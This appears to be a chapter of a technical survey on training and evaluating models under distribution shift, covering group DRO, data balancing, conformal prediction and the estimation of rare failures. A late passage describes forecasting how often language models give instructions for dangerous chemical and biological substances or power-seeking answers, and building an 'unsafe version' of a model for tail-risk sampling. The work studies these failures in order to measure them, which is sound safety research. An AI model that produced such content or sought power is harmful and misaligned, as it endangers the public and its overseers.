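Importance weighting requires the developer to know the distribution in use. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) instead chooses the model with the smallest worst-case risk over a set of distributions, often all those within some distance $\kappa$ of the training distribution:

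$$\min_f\ \max_{Q:\,D(Q\,\|\,P)\le\kappa}R_Q(f).$$

The distance is often an f-divergence, which is the average of $\varphi(w)$ over the training distribution. Here $w$ is the ratio of $Q$'s density to $P$'s, and $\varphi$ is a convex function that is zero at $w=1$, such as $(w-1)^2$.

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that the worst-case risk ranks classifiers in the same order as the ordinary risk if the loss is the error rate, the distance between distributions is an f-divergence, and the worst-case risk is below 100%. Under those conditions, minimising the worst-case risk favours the same classifier as minimising the ordinary risk.

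The reason is that every input counts as either 0 or 1. The worst nearby distribution makes all misclassified inputs more likely by the same factor, regardless of what they have in common. Only the total error rate $\varepsilon$ matters, and for $\varphi(w)=(w-1)^2$ the worst-case error is

$$\varepsilon+\sqrt{\kappa\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)},$$

which rises with $\varepsilon$ until it reaches 100%. Compare two classifiers for the hospital, with $\kappa=0.5$:

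| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Error on bedside images | 40% | 6% |
| Error on other images | 5% | 6% |
| Error on the archive | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| Worst case, any nearby distribution | 22.1% | 22.8% |
| Worst case, only the shares of the two groups change | 9.2% | 6.0% |

DRO prefers A, just as ERM does, although B would be far better in the epidemic. The set of distributions has no structure, so it includes one in which B's scattered mistakes all become common together. A real change is more likely to affect all bedside images at once. B is better when only changes of that kind are allowed, as in the last row.

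Models are usually trained on a smooth loss instead of the error rate, and Hu and colleagues need stronger conditions to extend their result to such losses. If the model can represent any function and the training distribution is known exactly, DRO with the usual losses has a solution that makes the same decisions as the best classifier for the training distribution. For limited models and finite data, they show that in binary classification a DRO solution is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss, which is more sensitive to outliers. In regression, where training and testing can use the same loss, DRO may give real robustness.

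Hu and colleagues propose that developers sort the training data into groups and let only each group's share of the data vary. On the Adult dataset, with one group per class, this reduced the worst-case error from 30.4% to 19.1% but raised the ordinary error from 15.3% to 18.7%. On the satimage dataset, the ordinary error rose from 25.2% to 32.2% and the worst-case error did not improve.

### Group DRO on the Waterbirds data

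Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied this idea to large neural networks. For one of their tests, called Waterbirds, they cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water or land. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In training, 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background:

| Training images | On water | On land |
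|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbirds | 184 | 3,498 |

A network that looks only at the background would get 95% of these images right and every image in the two smaller groups wrong.

Group DRO minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest. This covers every mixture of the four groups, because the risk under a mixture can't exceed the risk on its worst group. The algorithm works as follows:

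1. Give each group a weight of 1/4.
2. Pick a group at random and draw a training image from it.
3. Multiply that group's weight by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the loss on the image and $\eta$ is a small step size, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the loss on the image, by an amount proportional to the group's weight. Return to step 2.

For example, if $\eta=0.1$ and the loss on a photograph of a waterbird on land is 2, that group's weight rises from 0.25 to 0.29 and each of the others falls to 0.24. A group whose loss stays high keeps gaining weight until the network does better on it. The algorithm needs group labels during training, but the trained network takes only the photograph as input.

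Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with ERM on a ResNet-50 pretrained on other photographs. The table gives percentage accuracy on the Waterbirds test images. The average weights each group by its share of the training data.

| Settings | Average, ERM | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
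| Early stopping | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| Best found in a search | 97.0 | 93.5 | 63.7 | 91.4 |

With standard settings, both methods fit every training image, so the worst group's training loss was close to zero and group DRO could improve it very little. Both methods reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, but group DRO was already 17 points ahead on Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as similar in this case, which is true only of their CelebA result.

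A strong penalty prevents the network from fitting every training image, so it misclassifies some of them. With ERM, most of these errors were in the smallest groups, and training accuracy on the worst group was only 35.7%. Group DRO raised the worst group's training accuracy to 97.5%, and because the penalty also reduced overfitting, most of this accuracy carried over to new images.

The method tolerates imperfectly defined groups to some extent. The task on CelebA is to recognise blond hair, and the rarest group is blond men. Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with one for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used those four groups and 37.8% for ERM.

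But the groups used in training have to capture what will change at test time. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested methods after changing the make-up of the rare group, such as which species it contained. Most existing methods lost much of their worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, and the accuracy of one of the best methods on CelebA fell by about 34.7%.

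### Why weights can lose their effect

Giving the rare groups larger fixed weights works for a model that cannot fit all the data, such as the straight line fitted to $y=x^2$ in the previous section, because the weights determine where it makes its errors. But a large network may reach zero loss on every training example, and the weighted sum is then zero for any choice of weights.

The usual classification loss never quite reaches zero, but the effect of the weights still fades. Suppose a network classifies every training image correctly. Write $m$ for the margin, the lead of the correct class's score over the other's, and suppose that further training multiplies all scores by $s$. The loss on an image is then about $e^{-sm}$, and with a weight $w$ it becomes

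$$w\,e^{-sm}=e^{-s\left(m-\frac{\ln w}{s}\right)}.$$

A weight of 25 therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by $3.2/s$. Larger scores always lower the loss, so $s$ keeps growing and the reduction shrinks towards zero.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether this happens in practical networks. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but most had lost their effect after 1,000 passes through the data. On a typical test image, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label. Models with the same weights but different random seeds agreed 78% of the time, although a majority vote over nine seeds raises the 82% figure. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting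 for deep learning*, later gave a theoretical account of these findings.

A penalty on large network weights restored part of the effect of weighting, because it stops the scores from growing without limit. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Stopping early also preserves the effect. A language model in the same study took more than 100 passes through the training data to settle when the weighting was extreme, whereas developers typically fine-tune such a model for three or four. Developers can therefore make weighting work, but the strength of its effect then depends on the penalty and the stopping time, and Byrd and Lipton knew of no principled way to choose these.

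### Balanced subsets and last-layer retraining

Discarding data avoids this problem because it removes examples instead of rescaling their losses. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) cut every group down to the size of the smallest, which leaves 224 of 4,795 images for Waterbirds. They compared this with drawing from each group equally often and with group DRO, and tried 50 combinations of settings for each method. Besides the two image collections, they used MultiNLI, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and CivilComments, in which it detects toxic comments. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

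| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Equal sampling of groups | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Balanced subset | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

Group DRO has the best average only because of MultiNLI. In that dataset, the misleading feature is a negation word in the second sentence, and it affects a small share of the data. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing discards too much data just to remove a weak correlation. On the other three datasets, training on a balanced subset averages 82.2% and group DRO averages 81.3%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

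ERM reached 85.5% on Waterbirds, well above the 63.7% that Sagawa and colleagues had reported. The wider search for settings probably explains much of the difference. If so, careful tuning alone can achieve a large part of the improvement credited to special methods.

That tuning also requires group labels. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy, mean worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points for ERM, 14.9 for group DRO and 10.4 for the balanced subset. They conclude that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it. The balanced subset had a practical advantage, because it lost only 1.5 points without early stopping or a strong penalty, while group DRO lost 10.3.

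Surprisingly, removing data to balance the groups can help. One explanation concerns classifiers that place their boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of each class. A large group contains more extreme examples than a small one, and these can push the boundary into the region where the small group's examples lie. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that, for such classifiers, balancing reduces worst-group error when the features have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common.

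*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) proposes training a network on all the data by ERM, then retraining only its last layer on a small group-balanced set. The idea is that the network has already learned to represent both the bird and the background, so only the importance it gives to each needs to change.

*SAGE* (2026) reports that last-layer retraining reached 92.9% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group and 93.3% on average, compared with 89.9% and 92.0% for group DRO. But Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that on medical data last-layer retraining can improve results on the worst group while remaining susceptible to spurious features. Retraining only the last layer also can't add features that the earlier layers didn't learn.

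### When nobody has labelled the groups

Developers often don't know which groups matter, or can't afford to label them. *ProME* (2026) sorts current methods by whether they need group labels for training, for validation or not at all. Many of those that train without group labels look for examples that an ordinary model finds difficult. "Just Train Twice", for instance, trains a model briefly, then trains a second on data in which the examples the first got wrong appear many times, on the assumption that they come mostly from rare groups. In the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, Just Train Twice had an average worst-group accuracy of 74.1%, against 73.5% for ERM and 76.2% for drawing equally often from each class, which requires only the ordinary labels.

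In the broadest comparison, *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and health records. They found that the algorithms improved worst-group accuracy under some types of shift but not others, and that choosing the model with the best accuracy on its worst class worked surprisingly well without group labels. A developer can therefore avoid some of the loss that Idrissi and colleagues measured, though probably only if the neglected groups tend to belong to one class.

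Newer results suggest that estimated groups can sometimes replace labelled ones. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports an average worst-group accuracy across five tabular datasets of 72.6% when its method estimated the groups and 73.7% when it used the true ones. Group DRO with the true groups reached 71.8%. In the *SAGE* comparison, a method without group labels reached 88.7% on Waterbirds, close to group DRO. These figures are weaker evidence than the comparison by Yang and colleagues because they come from researchers who were proposing new methods and chose which others to compare them with.

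These methods all depend on having rare examples in the training data. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) compares the usual Waterbirds data with a version in which the background matches the bird in every training image. Worst-group accuracy fell from 64.9% to 46.4% for ERM, and from 79.1% to 61.5% for Learning from Failure, another method that emphasises difficult examples. Learning from Failure still did better than ERM on the second version, but worse than ERM did on the usual data.

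### Training for an unknown but varied use

A developer may be unable to specify the groups or the distribution in use, but still expect varied inputs. For this case, Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing to any diverse distribution*, assume that the inputs come from a known, bounded domain and that the rule linking inputs to outputs doesn't change. They measure variety by entropy, which is highest for the uniform distribution, and consider every distribution whose entropy is within $\gamma$ of that maximum. For example, the entropy of a distribution spread evenly over half the domain is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, below the maximum.

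They prove that if a developer could reach the same error rate, below 50%, on any training distribution, then the uniform one would give the best guarantee for the worst case. This fits with the theorem of Hu and colleagues. The entropy gap is an f-divergence from the uniform distribution, so the worst-case error ranks classifiers by their error under that distribution. If that error is $r_u$, the worst-case error is at most

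$$\min\left\{\frac{\gamma+\ln2}{-\ln r_u},\ r_u+\sqrt{\gamma/2}\right\}.$$

With $\gamma=\ln2$, an error of 1% under the uniform distribution guarantees a worst-case error of at most 30%, and an error of 0.1% guarantees at most 20%.

The guarantee weakens quickly in high dimensions. If the inputs in use may cover only half the range of each of 20 independent features, $\gamma$ is $20\ln2$, and $r_u$ has to be below one in a million to guarantee a worst-case error below 100%. The domain also has to be chosen sensibly, since samples from a uniform distribution over pixel values are almost all noise. Loukas and colleagues note that the theorem does not account for inductive bias or the error from finite samples, and that it is less relevant to developers who know something about the inputs in use.

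Uniform data are rarely available. One of two proposed substitutes is to weight each training example by the inverse of its estimated density, with a cap or smoothing to control the instability that Cortes and colleagues described. This can reportedly improve on ERM in realistic tasks if the density estimate is reasonably good, but good estimates are hard to get for images.

The other method is gentle fine-tuning, which keeps a pretrained model close to its starting point. A theorem bounds the worst-case error by the training error plus twice the distance between the distributions of models before and after fine-tuning. The proof assumes that the initial models guess each answer equally often, so they get half of all yes-or-no questions wrong. Reducing the training error to 5% then requires a distance of at least 0.9, which puts the bound above 100%. The theorem may help explain why small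 changes are safer, but it doesn't give developers a usable limit on the error.

### The cost, and the alternative of collecting more

Methods that improve results on rare groups usually lower average accuracy somewhat. In the tuned comparison by Sagawa and colleagues, group DRO lowered the average from 97.0% to 93.5% on Waterbirds, from 94.9% to 92.9% on CelebA and from 82.8% to 81.4% on MultiNLI. Yang and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy also trades off against other measures of performance.

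Whether group DRO's lower average accuracy is worth accepting depends on how common the rare group will be. On Waterbirds, group DRO has the higher average accuracy once waterbirds on land make up more than about 12% of images, roughly ten times their share in training. This assumes that they are the worst group for both methods and that the other groups keep their relative shares. Below that share, a hospital may still accept a lower average if mistakes on the rare group are more harmful.

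Collecting more data from the original source would help only slowly. Idrissi and colleagues question the advice to "just collect more data" because discarding most of the common images did little harm, but their results concern images of the common groups. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, limits the balanced subset to 224 images. Adding only 128 photographs of that group would allow a subset of 736, because the next-smallest group has 184. At the original proportions, a developer would have to collect about 11,000 photographs to get those 128.

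None of the training methods adds information about the rare group. A weight of 25 on one bedside image doesn't show how 25 different patients would look, and a high density ratio still means that more samples are needed. A developer who can collect more rare examples will therefore probably gain more from doing so than from changing the training method, and weighting or balancing can then make fuller use of those examples. Some of them should go into the validation set, because even ERM lost more than 15 points of worst-group accuracy when Idrissi and colleagues chose its settings without group labels.

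## How can performance on rare inputs be measured and guaranteed?

Rare examples in a validation set help a hospital choose between models. With enough further examples, it can also put a limit on how often the chosen model fails on such cases. Suppose the hospital tests its classifier on $n$ independent cases that played no part in training or in choosing the model, and the classifier makes no mistakes. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of this result is

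$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-pn},$$

which is 5% when $pn=\ln 20\approx 3$. The hospital can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about $3/n$.

### Counting failures in a rare region

Suppose the hospital requires a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 on a kind of image that makes up 1 in 10,000 of all its images. It would need to test the classifier on about 3,000 of these images without a failure, and finding that many would take about 30 million images drawn at random. A collection the size of Zech and colleagues' (158,323 images) would contain about 16. Even if the classifier got all 16 right, its failure rate on such images could still be as high as 17%.

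To pass this test reliably, a model has to be much better than the requirement. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000 would get through 3,000 cases without a failure only 22% of the time, and one with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would do so 74% of the time. If the hospital decides in advance to allow one failure, it needs about 4,700 cases, and the better model would then pass 92% of the time.

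Targeted sampling avoids the 30 million random draws by collecting cases directly from the rare region. For example, a specialist clinic might supply 3,000 X-rays of adults whose organs are arranged in mirror image. This works if the hospital can recognise such cases without using the classifier's answers, and if the clinic's patients resemble the ones the hospital will see.

The second condition is easy to violate. Suppose that a tenth of these adults also have a heart defect, and that the classifier fails on 5% of them and on nobody else. Its failure rate in the region is then 0.5%, five times the limit. A representative sample of 3,000 X-rays would produce about 15 failures, but if the clinic sends patients with heart defects elsewhere, its 3,000 X-rays will produce none. Testing on simulated images carries the same risk, because it measures how often the classifier fails on the images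 the simulator tends to produce, which may differ from those of real patients.

### Worst groups and worst subpopulations

Yu and colleagues argue that finding out where a model does well or badly is more practical than trying to build one that handles every shift. The simplest way to find out is to measure the error rate in each named group and report the highest, as researchers do when they evaluate group DRO.

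Each group needs its own sample, and the samples have to be larger if there are many groups. If the hospital tests 20 groups, sees no failures and wants 95% confidence that all 20 limits hold, the upper limit on each group's failure rate rises from $3/n$ to about $6/n$. The lowest measured accuracy also tends to be too low. If a model's true accuracy is 90% in each of 20 groups and the hospital tests 100 images per group, the lowest result will be around 84% on average.

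Developers can't name every group that might matter. Worst-subpopulation evaluation therefore considers every subpopulation $A$ that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the inputs:

$$\max_{A:\,P(X\in A)\ge\alpha}P(\text{error}\mid X\in A).$$

The error rate of the worst subpopulation depends on how finely subpopulations can divide the inputs. The classifier errs on 40% of bedside images, which are 2% of the archive, and on 5% of the rest. If any $\alpha=10\%$ of the images can form a subpopulation, the worst one contains all the misclassified images and has an error rate of 57%. This is just the overall error rate of 5.7% divided by $\alpha$, so it adds no information about where the model is weak.

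If subpopulations can differ only in their proportion of bedside images, with images of each kind selected at random, the worst one consists of all the bedside images and enough others to reach 10%, and has an error rate of 12%. Adding age, ward and diagnosis to the features can reveal weaknesses that the machine alone does not, but with enough features every image becomes unique and the estimate moves back towards 57%.

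Developers often find the groups of inputs on which a model does badly by looking through its mistakes, but they then need fresh data to measure how badly it does on them. Suppose a classifier is 94% accurate on every kind of image, and a developer picks out 200 different groups of 100 images from the test set. The lowest measured accuracy among these groups will probably be below 88%, purely by chance. On 100 new images of the same kind, the expected accuracy is 94%. If the developer had retrained the model in between, the retraining would seem to have helped even if it had no effect.

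Searching for safe groups is more dangerous. If the same classifier is tested on 200 groups of 50 images, it will make no mistakes in about nine of them. The $3/n$ rule would give each of those groups an upper limit just below 6%, which is lower than the true error rate. The rule applies only to groups that the developer chose before seeing the results.

### Dividing a drop in performance among its causes

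Suppose the hospital's classifier does worse at another hospital. Error rates by group show where it fails, but choosing the right remedy also requires knowing why. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide a drop in performance into parts due to more frequent hard cases, a changed relationship between inputs and labels, and inputs that were rare or absent in training.

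Let $P$ be the training distribution and $Q$ the distribution in use, and let $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ be the model's average loss on input $x$ under each. Losses under $P$ and $Q$ are comparable only for inputs that occur in both, so Cai and colleagues introduce a shared distribution $S$, with a density proportional to

$$\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

It is high where both densities are high and zero where either is zero. The increase in risk is then

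$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{more frequent hard cases}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P]}_{\text{changed rule}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{rare or unseen inputs}}.$$

An invented example shows how this works. All figures are percentages.

| | Standing adults | Bedside images | Newborns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share at the first hospital ($P$) | 80 | 20 | 0 |
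| Share at the second hospital ($Q$) | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Share in the shared distribution ($S$) | 67 | 33 | 0 |
| Error at the first hospital | 5 | 20 | – |
| Error at the second hospital | 10 | 20 | 40 |

The overall error rate is 8% at the first hospital and 20% at the second. Moving from $P$ to $S$ raises it from 8% to 10%, because bedside images, which are harder, are more frequent in $S$. Switching to the second hospital's error rates then raises it from 10% to 13.3%, because the classifier errs more often on standing adults there. Moving from $S$ to $Q$ adds the remaining 6.7 points.

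Newborns account for five of those 6.7 points. The rest comes from bedside images, which are more common at the second hospital than in the shared distribution. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the division between frequent hard cases and rare inputs can be somewhat arbitrary, and suggest treating the two as similar in practice.

To estimate the terms, a developer trains a second classifier on equal numbers of images from each hospital to predict which hospital an image comes from. If $\pi(x)$ is the predicted probability that image $x$ comes from the second hospital, the developer weights images from the first hospital by $\pi(x)$ and those from the second by $1-\pi(x)$. These weights never exceed 1 before rescaling, whereas density ratios can be very large. The method needs only enough labelled data from the second hospital to test a model, not to train one.

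Cai and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts whether people have a job. Its accuracy is 70% in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% in Maryland. If most of the drop came from hard cases being more common in Maryland, they would give more weight to West Virginians who resemble Marylanders. If it came from a change in how the features relate to employment, they would collect new labels in Maryland or look for additional features that make the relation stable. If it came from rare or unseen inputs, they would survey the Maryland groups mostly missing from the West Virginian data.

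The method fails if the two distributions share no inputs, because the second classifier can then identify the source of every input, for instance from a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images. Developers can compare a few chosen features instead of whole images, but a difference outside those features will look like a changed rule. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) offers a more detailed breakdown with confidence intervals, but also assumes that the two distributions overlap.

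### Estimating failures too rare to observe

A test without failures gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. Estimating the rate itself requires observing some failures, but a random sample of $n$ inputs will almost always contain none if the rate is far below $1/n$. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that such a sample can't distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$. Over ten billion requests, a model would fail about once at the first rate and almost certainly never at the second.

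Wu and Hilton tested ways of estimating such probabilities on language models with one, two and four layers. They fed the models random sequences of tokens (words or word fragments). The rare event was the model predicting a particular token as the most likely to come next. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each of eight distributions to approximate the true probabilities, and picked tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, so random sampling would usually have missed the event.

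One approach was importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution $q$, in which the event is more common. It corrects for the change with density ratios, as importance weighting does in training, giving each input the weight $p(x)/q(x)$, where $p$ is the original distribution. For example, if the event occurs in 100 of 1,000 inputs drawn from $q$, and each of these 100 inputs is a million times rarer under $p$ than under $q$, the estimated probability is $0.1\times10^{-6}=10^{-7}$. Wu and Hilton built $q$ by using the model's gradients to find tokens that made the target more likely. The estimate is correct on average, but if $q$ rarely reaches some of the inputs that cause the event, a typical estimate will be too low.

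The other approach, activation extrapolation, estimates the probability of an event without finding an input that causes it. For the best version, Wu and Hilton recorded the network's internal activity just before its output for $n$ random inputs. They split each record into a part that strongly affects the target token and a remainder. Combining every first part with every remainder gives $n^2$ artificial records, or over four billion from 65,536 runs. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the token. This treats the two parts as independent, although the method ensures only that they are uncorrelated.

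Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation, and both beat random sampling. Wu and Hilton still see promise in extrapolation, because it can be easy to estimate the probability of a failure even when finding an example is hard. They give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from the input. Finding an input that produces one particular code is infeasible, but we can estimate that code's probability immediately by treating the codes as random.

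Wu and Hilton used the true probabilities, which a developer would not have, to adjust each method's estimates before scoring them. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without this adjustment. Importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens, while extrapolation overestimated probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

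Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. Let $s$ measure how close the network's internal activity is to producing the token, and let the thresholds $L_1<L_2<\dots<L_K$ rise to the point where it does. Then

$$P(s\ge L_K)=P(s\ge L_1)\prod_{k=2}^{K}P(s\ge L_k\mid s\ge L_{k-1}).$$

At each step, the method keeps the records above a threshold, makes slightly altered copies of them, and raises the threshold. Nine steps with a probability of 1/10 each give $10^{-9}$. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat extrapolation on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, extrapolation could do better because its errors were mostly overestimates. A developer worried about a catastrophic failure might therefore prefer extrapolation,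 even though it is more biased.

Some of the altered records may not correspond to any text. For events with a probability of $10^{-9}$, the "true" value is estimated from about four occurrences, so its relative standard error is about 48%. Parulekar and Liu used the same small models as Wu and Hilton, and they regard their estimates as diagnostic evidence rather than a safety certificate.

Random tokens and one-token outputs are also far from the failures that developers worry about. Newer methods estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes altering a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, sampling harmful answers from that version, and weighting them as in importance sampling. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples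 only from the original model and periodically shifts computation towards partial answers that seem to be leading to the rare event. It reports more efficient and reliable estimates than random sampling, on both small and modern large models.

### Forecasting the worst query in a large deployment

Rare failures can also come from a few unusually dangerous queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025) predict how dangerous the worst query will be in a deployment much larger than the test. For each test query they measure an elicitation probability $p$, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be above zero even if no answer in the test showed the behaviour.

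They convert each probability to a score $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$. If $\psi_n$ is the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, extreme-value theory suggests that for many distributions and large $n$,

$$\log\frac{1}{n}\approx a\,\psi_n+b.$$

Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. On this line, every tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies $-\log p$ by the same factor. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has one above $10^{-4}$. The exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is that one query in 10,000 has a probability above about 0.2%, and one in 100,000 has one above about 1.7%.

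Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries seeking instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, both from 2024. Most of the experiments measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, because this takes only a single run. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

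The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. But the average error across all settings was a factor of about 50 ($10^{1.7}$). If the 72% refers to the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Fitting a log-normal distribution to all the test queries gave a larger average error, a factor of about 250, and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the forecasts based on the highest scores.

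Another experiment used multiple-choice questions about matters such as seeking power, and varied the instructions that set up the model as an assistant. The forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. In the cases that matter most, where no test instruction had raised this probability above 50%, they were off by 14 points, compared with 18 for the log-normal method.

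The extrapolation assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and that the ten highest scores already follow the straight line. Attackers who change their queries after studying the model would violate the first assumption. The deployments in the experiments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but checking this would have been too expensive.

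### Answers with a chosen coverage rate

An estimated failure rate doesn't tell a doctor how far to trust the prediction for the next patient. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers that contains the correct one at a chosen rate, called the coverage. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a simple version. For 90% coverage of a number, such as the days a patient will stay in hospital, it works as follows:

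1. Train a model on one part of the records.
2. Calculate the size of the model's error on each of the other $m$ records.
3. Sort these errors and let $r$ be the one in position $0.9(m+1)$, rounded up.
4. For a new patient, give the range from $r$ below the model's prediction to $r$ above it.

With 999 records in the second part, $r$ is the 900th smallest error. If the new patient comes from the same distribution, the patient's error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it is no larger than $r$ with 90% probability. This holds for any model and any distribution, though a poor model gives wide ranges. For a diagnosis, the result may be a set containing both "pneumonia" and "healthy", and the hospital can pass such cases to a doctor.

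The 90% is an average over patients. If a group makes up 5% of patients and its ranges never contain the correct answer, coverage is still 90% overall as long as it is 94.7% for everyone else:

$$0.05\times0+0.95\times0.947\approx0.90.$$

Barber and colleagues give the example of a method with 95% coverage overall but none for patients under 25, who make up 5% of the total. If a density shift made these patients half of the total, the overall guarantee would fail and coverage would drop to 47%.

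Ideally, coverage would be 90% for every individual input. Barber and colleagues recount a proof that no method can guarantee this for all distributions unless its ranges have infinite expected length at almost every input whose individual probability is zero. When features vary continuously, that means nearly every input. Suppose the true answers change abruptly in a tiny neighbourhood of one patient's feature values. The records will almost certainly contain nobody from that neighbourhood, so they look the same with or without the change. A method that guarantees 90% coverage in both cases must therefore allow for any answer there.

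A method with 99.5% coverage overall has at least 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 5% of patients, because even if all its failures fall in one such group, they affect at most a tenth of it. But if errors follow a normal distribution, 99.5% ranges are about 1.7 times as wide as 90% ranges. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do meaningfully better than this simple approach if the 90% guarantee has to cover every possible group of that size.

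If the hospital names the groups in advance, it can carry out steps 2 to 4 separately for each group, which gives 90% coverage in each. A finite range needs at least nine records from the group, because with fewer, position $0.9(m+1)$ lies beyond the end of the list. With exactly nine, $r$ is the largest of the nine errors. Coverage is then 90% on average over possible sets of nine records, but there is a 13% chance that the hospital's own set gives coverage below 80%.

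Groups often overlap, and a patient may be elderly, diabetic and bedridden at once. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees*, treat coverage in a group as coverage under a density shift that makes everyone else disappear. A developer chooses a finite list of functions $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_k$ of the input, for instance one per group. Their method then guarantees 90% coverage under every density shift whose density ratio has the form

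$$w(x)=\beta_1\phi_1(x)+\dots+\beta_k\phi_k(x)\ge0.$$

This includes each named group and every mixture of them. For richer families of shifts, exact coverage is impossible, so the method estimates how far coverage may be off. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes other compromises, such as an approximate guarantee under an extra assumption about how the errors are distributed.

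### Averages that remain accurate when the mix of patients changes

A health authority may care less about predictions for individual patients than about totals, such as how many pneumonia cases to expect at a new hospital. A model's predicted probabilities can add up to the right total at one hospital and the wrong one at another. Suppose that 60% of bedside patients have pneumonia but the model predicts 40%, while 10% of other patients have it and the model predicts 10.4%. If 2% of a hospital's patients are bedside patients, the true and predicted overall rates are both about 11%. If half are, the true rate is 35% and the predicted rate is about 25%.

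A model is calibrated if, among the patients to whom it gives a probability of 30%, about 30% have the disease, and likewise for every other probability. Multicalibration requires this within many groups at once. A weaker condition, called multi-accuracy, applies to a chosen class $\mathcal{C}$ of functions $c$, which may stand for groups or for weights on the inputs:

$$\left|\mathbb{E}\big[c(X)\,(Y-f(X))\big]\right|\le\alpha\quad\text{for every }c\in\mathcal{C}.$$

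Here $Y$ is 1 if the patient has pneumonia and 0 otherwise, and $f(X)$ is the predicted probability. To meet the condition, a developer can search held-out data for a function $c$ that violates it, correct the predictions accordingly, and repeat until none is left.

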